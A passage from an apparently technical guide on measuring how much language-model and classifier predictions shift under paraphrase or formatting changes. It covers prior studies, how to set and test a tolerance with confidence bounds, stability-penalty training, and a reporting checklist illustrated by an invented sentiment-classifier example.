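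They then compared these effects under different prompt templates for 50 open models. In one case, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the correct answer to a wrong one on a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The effect of "lay" with "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together went from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

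Qin and colleagues see this as instability that is hidden in the output. But they compared it with unchanged answers, not unchanged probabilities, and a distance between P and Q would detect some of it. Their index also gives every reversal the maximum score of 2, so a change from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one from 0.9 to −0.9. Internal changes that cancel out don't affect someone who uses only the output.

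The large set of models is more useful for finding what goes with lower sensitivity. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and nearly all chat models were less sensitive than the base models they were trained from. Models that use all their parameters for every token were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually reduced it most. Most of the tests changed only formatting, but a smaller experiment with paraphrases showed the same pattern.

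Other evidence on size is mixed. Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more stable, and that reasoning before answering made them more stable still. However, *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models were slightly more sensitive to phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size, but their five models differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

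The finding on chat models conflicts with *Mapping from Meaning*, where wording accounted for 38% of the spread in a Llama 2 chat model's answers and 34% in its base model's. Those figures come from TriviaQA, with two wordings of each question and six answers to each wording. To avoid dividing zero by zero, the formula adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator, so a question that gets the same answer every time scores 50%. A chat model could therefore get a higher average just by repeating its answers more often. With six wordings and two answers to each, a model insensitive to wording would also score about 50%, and the gap between the two models shrinks to less than one point.

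Shortcuts in the training data are another possible cause, since a paraphrase may remove a word that the model relies on. Srikanth and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training a model on only part of each problem. On the three datasets they tested, RoBERTa's consistency was 87–91% on problems that probably contained a shortcut and 84–94% on the rest. Shortcuts therefore cannot explain most of the inconsistency.

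### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance is the largest average shift an evaluator will accept, and the evaluator should set it before the test. One way to set it is to use the margins. A label can flip only if the TV is at least half the margin, so if 95% of inputs have a margin of at least 0.20, a TV below 0.10 cannot flip the label on any of those inputs.

Another way is to set a limit based on the cost of a flip. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 messages a day, each flip costs £5 to put right, and the owner will accept a cost of £100 a day. That allows 20 flips, or 2%. If the system uses only the top label, the evaluator can apply this limit directly to the share of pairs that flip. If the evaluator tests 149 independent inputs with one paraphrase each and none flips, the upper 95% confidence bound on the flip rate is just under 2%.

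For an average distance, the evaluator calculates a one-sided upper bound and requires it to lie below the tolerance. With a mean TV of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.01, the 95% bound is

0.06 + 1.645 × 0.01 = 0.076

The upper bound is below a tolerance of 0.10, so the model passes. If the standard error were 0.03, the upper bound would be 0.109 and the result would be inconclusive. The model fails only if the lower bound is above the tolerance, as it would be with a mean of 0.13 and a standard error of 0.01. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small study can easily find no significant shift, so evaluators would be more likely to pass a model if they collected less data.

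The number of inputs needed depends on how close the model's true average distance is to the tolerance. If the distances have a standard deviation of 0.12 across inputs, a model with a true average of 0.06 needs about 56 inputs for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true average of 0.09 needs about 890.

The test should use the distance without subtracting the noise floor, so that noise and faulty paraphrases usually make the test harder to pass. A filter that discards difficult paraphrases makes the test easier to pass, and a bad model can then pass it.

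The average can hide a group of inputs with large shifts. If 90% of inputs have an average TV of 0.04 and the rest have 0.24, the overall average is still 0.06. The evaluator should apply the tolerance separately to important groups, such as texts in a particular dialect. A classifier that gives the same output for every input would pass all these tests, so the evaluator must also set a minimum accuracy.

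### Models trained to reduce the distance

Developers can train a classifier to keep its predictions stable by adding a penalty to its training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ × average distance

If λ is too large, the easiest way to reduce the total is to give every input the same prediction. A milder problem is that the classifier may learn the habits of whoever wrote the training paraphrases. If one language model wrote them and often replaced "film" with "movie", the classifier can learn to treat those words alike without becoming more stable when people rephrase whole sentences.

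The test paraphrases need to come from a source not used in training, and the inputs should be new too. Suppose training cuts the average total variation distance from 0.12 to 0.03 (75%) on new paraphrases from the generator used in training, but only from 0.12 to 0.10 (17%) on paraphrases written by people. The 17% reduction is the better guide to how the classifier will behave with users.

A second language model may not be a different enough source of paraphrases, because the automatic paraphrases Srikanth and colleagues tested were less varied than the human ones. Developers should also avoid using the unseen source to make decisions such as choosing λ, or they will gradually fit the classifier to it.

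Finally, the test should include edits that change the correct answer, such as replacing "running" with "sprinting" in a hypothesis. If the penalty has made the classifier ignore such changes, the low distance between its predictions is a fault.

### What a report must state

A reader should be able to repeat the measurement and reach a different verdict with a different tolerance. The table lists what this requires, with entries for an invented test of a two-label sentiment classifier:

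| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Name, version and date of the test; softmax probabilities from one run per text |
| Inputs | 150 reviews drawn at random, half positive; none removed for wrong predictions |
| Paraphrases | Four per review, by people whose texts played no part in training; whole review reworded |
| Checks on meaning | Readers rejected 9%; a second check found faults in 2% of those accepted |
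| Distance and averaging | TV, averaged within each review and then over reviews |
| Noise floor | Below 0.001 |
| Average shift | 0.06, with a standard error of 0.01 calculated over reviews |
| Large shifts | 5% of pairs moved by more than 0.30 |
| Flips | 18 of 600 pairs (3%); at least one flip in 12 of 150 reviews (8%) |
| Direction | 7 flips corrected an error and 11 caused one |
| Accuracy | 91.3% on originals, 90.7% on paraphrases |
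| Check for a constant classifier | Average TV of 0.47 between unrelated reviews |
| Tolerance and reason | 0.10, set before the test because 95% of pilot reviews had a margin of at least 0.20 |
| Verdict | Pass, with an upper 95% bound of 0.076 |
| Data | The texts, with P and Q for every pair |
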